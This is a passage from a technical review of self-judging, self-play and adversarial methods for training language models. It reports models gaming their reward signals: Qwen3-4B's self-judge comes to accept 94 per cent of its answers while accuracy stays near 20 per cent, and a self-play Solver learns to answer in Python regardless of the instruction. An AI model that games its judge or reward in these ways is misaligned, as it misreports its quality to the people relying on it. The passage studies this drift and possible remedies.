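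Wu and colleagues warn that a self-judging model can drift towards its own biases without continuous grounding in real data, but they don't measure this drift. Zhou (2026) measures it in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems in a format that left no room for reasoning, judged its own answers without seeing the correct one, and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

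Other judges made the same mistakes. A panel of three models from different families accepted 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent after one round, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer. In a control run, Zhou instead rewarded exact agreement with the correct answer. The judge's acceptance rate didn't become inflated, and accuracy rose by about three points. The problem therefore came from the self-judgement rather than the training method.

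Such a gap can be large only when a model makes many mistakes. The judge can't accept more than 100 per cent of answers, so its acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the error rate. When the model could reason before answering and was right 84 per cent of the time, the gap was only 9 points.

Zhou also found a remedy that needs no reference answers. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before using the candidate answer, it accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9 per cent when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. Using this judge's verdicts as the reward kept false acceptances at zero during training. The information about which answers were right came from the judge, which could solve about 93 per cent of the problems by itself, far more than the generator could in its restricted format. The remedy would be weaker on problems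 that the judge can't solve.

An anchored discriminator would train on these convincing errors with the label "fake", but it might not learn to recognise them. In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator relied on the size of an edit and didn't improve accuracy by itself.

### Self-play without training data

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the training prompts. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays two roles. The Challenger writes an instruction and the Solver writes several answers to it. The Solver's reward for each answer is that answer's score, and the Challenger's reward is the negative of the average score, so the Challenger learns to write instructions that the Solver handles badly.

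The main outside signal is the score from Skywork-Reward-V2, a frozen reward model trained on preference data, so the paper's term "data-free" applies only to the prompts. A KL penalty keeps both roles close to the starting model and discourages the Challenger from writing meaningless text. In the full version, the starting model also grades each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction is clear and the answer useful. Kuba and colleagues added this grade because self-play sometimes degenerated. With a different reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when that made no sense.

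The table shows how often each model beat the original on AlpacaEval. The original would win about 33 per cent of the time against itself, because ties count separately.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing prompts | 40.9 |
| Self-play without the quality grade | 40.1 |
| Self-play with the quality grade | 40.6 |
| Existing prompts, then self-play without the grade | 40.0 |
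| Existing prompts, then self-play with the grade | 43.1 |

Self-play did about as well as training on existing prompts. The further gain to 43.1 could be due to chance, because AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gains were largest on open-ended conversation, but results on typical chatbot questions got worse after the second stage. The Challenger's instructions also became less natural. An early one was about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and a much later one required a mixture of Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. A discriminator with real user prompts could penalise this drift, but the reward model scores only the answers.

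*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random weights instead of a trained model. A generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a second model, the learner, trains to predict the bytes they output. The generator gets a higher reward when a program's output would change the learner's weights in the direction of the learner's past progress. Rewarding unpredictable output would fail, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and contain nothing to learn.

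The learner's predictions improved on text, images, music and speech, although it never trained on any of them. They improved much more slowly when the programs came from fixed random sampling. The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers within 512 rounds, while a search of 164 million random programs found none. Training on artificial grammars, which Cowsik and colleagues designed by hand to resemble the structure of language, still worked better for text and code.

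Some outside signals remain. People chose the programming language and added ten ready-made instructions to it. A KL penalty pulls the generator towards a fixed distribution that favours short programs. Natural data never updated the weights, but Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on web text and DNA to choose the learning rates, the batch size and the strength of that penalty.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works at a useful scale. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as copying and counting, from facts about a particular world, and accept that self-play can't recover the facts. More compute wouldn't help, because the training loop contains no information about whether, for example, A occurs 70 or 30 per cent of the time in human text.

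### Where each method uses real samples

The adversarial methods in earlier sections keep such facts in the training loop, but they use real samples at different points. A dash marks a point where a method uses no real samples.

| Method | Discriminator's training | Generator's prompt or loss | Discriminator's input when it scores an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGAN | Human reviews and news | Human text around the blanks | Human text around the blanks |
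| SPIN | Real answers, in the same step as the generator | Loss raises the real answer relative to the generated one | – |
| SGALM | Human-written problems | Four of those problems in each prompt | – |
| RARO | Expert answers | – | Expert's answer to the same question |
| GAD | Teacher's answers | SFT on the teacher's answers beforehand | – |
| VARL, bug fixing | Human fixes | – | – |

The real samples used to train the discriminator define the generator's target, which is the role the mixture formula gives them. They affect the generator only through the discriminator's scores, which are only as good as the discriminator's ability to distinguish real from generated samples by the relevant differences.

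Real examples in a generator's prompt act before the reward does, by changing which samples the generator produces. They can bring back a kind of output that the model would rarely produce without them, so the discriminator can reward it. But if the generator misreads the examples or always copies the same feature, only the reward can reduce that tendency.

Including an expert's answer to a question in the critic's prompt gives the critic a standard for judging other answers to it. The critic doesn't have to store that standard in its weights, so it is less likely to memorise the real set. The expert's answer also makes each verdict more specific, but the method needs a reference answer for every training question. SGALM can generate new questions because its discriminator doesn't need reference answers for them.

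No experiment on these methods removes all the real samples while leaving the rest of the loop unchanged. The version of SGALM that updates only the generator comes closest, but its prompts still contain real examples.

A fuller test would train four versions, covering every combination of with and without real samples in the discriminator's training and with and without real examples in the generator's prompt. Prompts without real examples could contain the model's own earlier problems instead, to keep the length and format the same. A second experiment could vary the share of genuine samples in the discriminator's "real" set, using 100, 20, 1 and 0 per cent. If the mixture formula holds in practice, the generator should approach the real distribution more slowly as that share falls, and at 0 per cent it should only drift.
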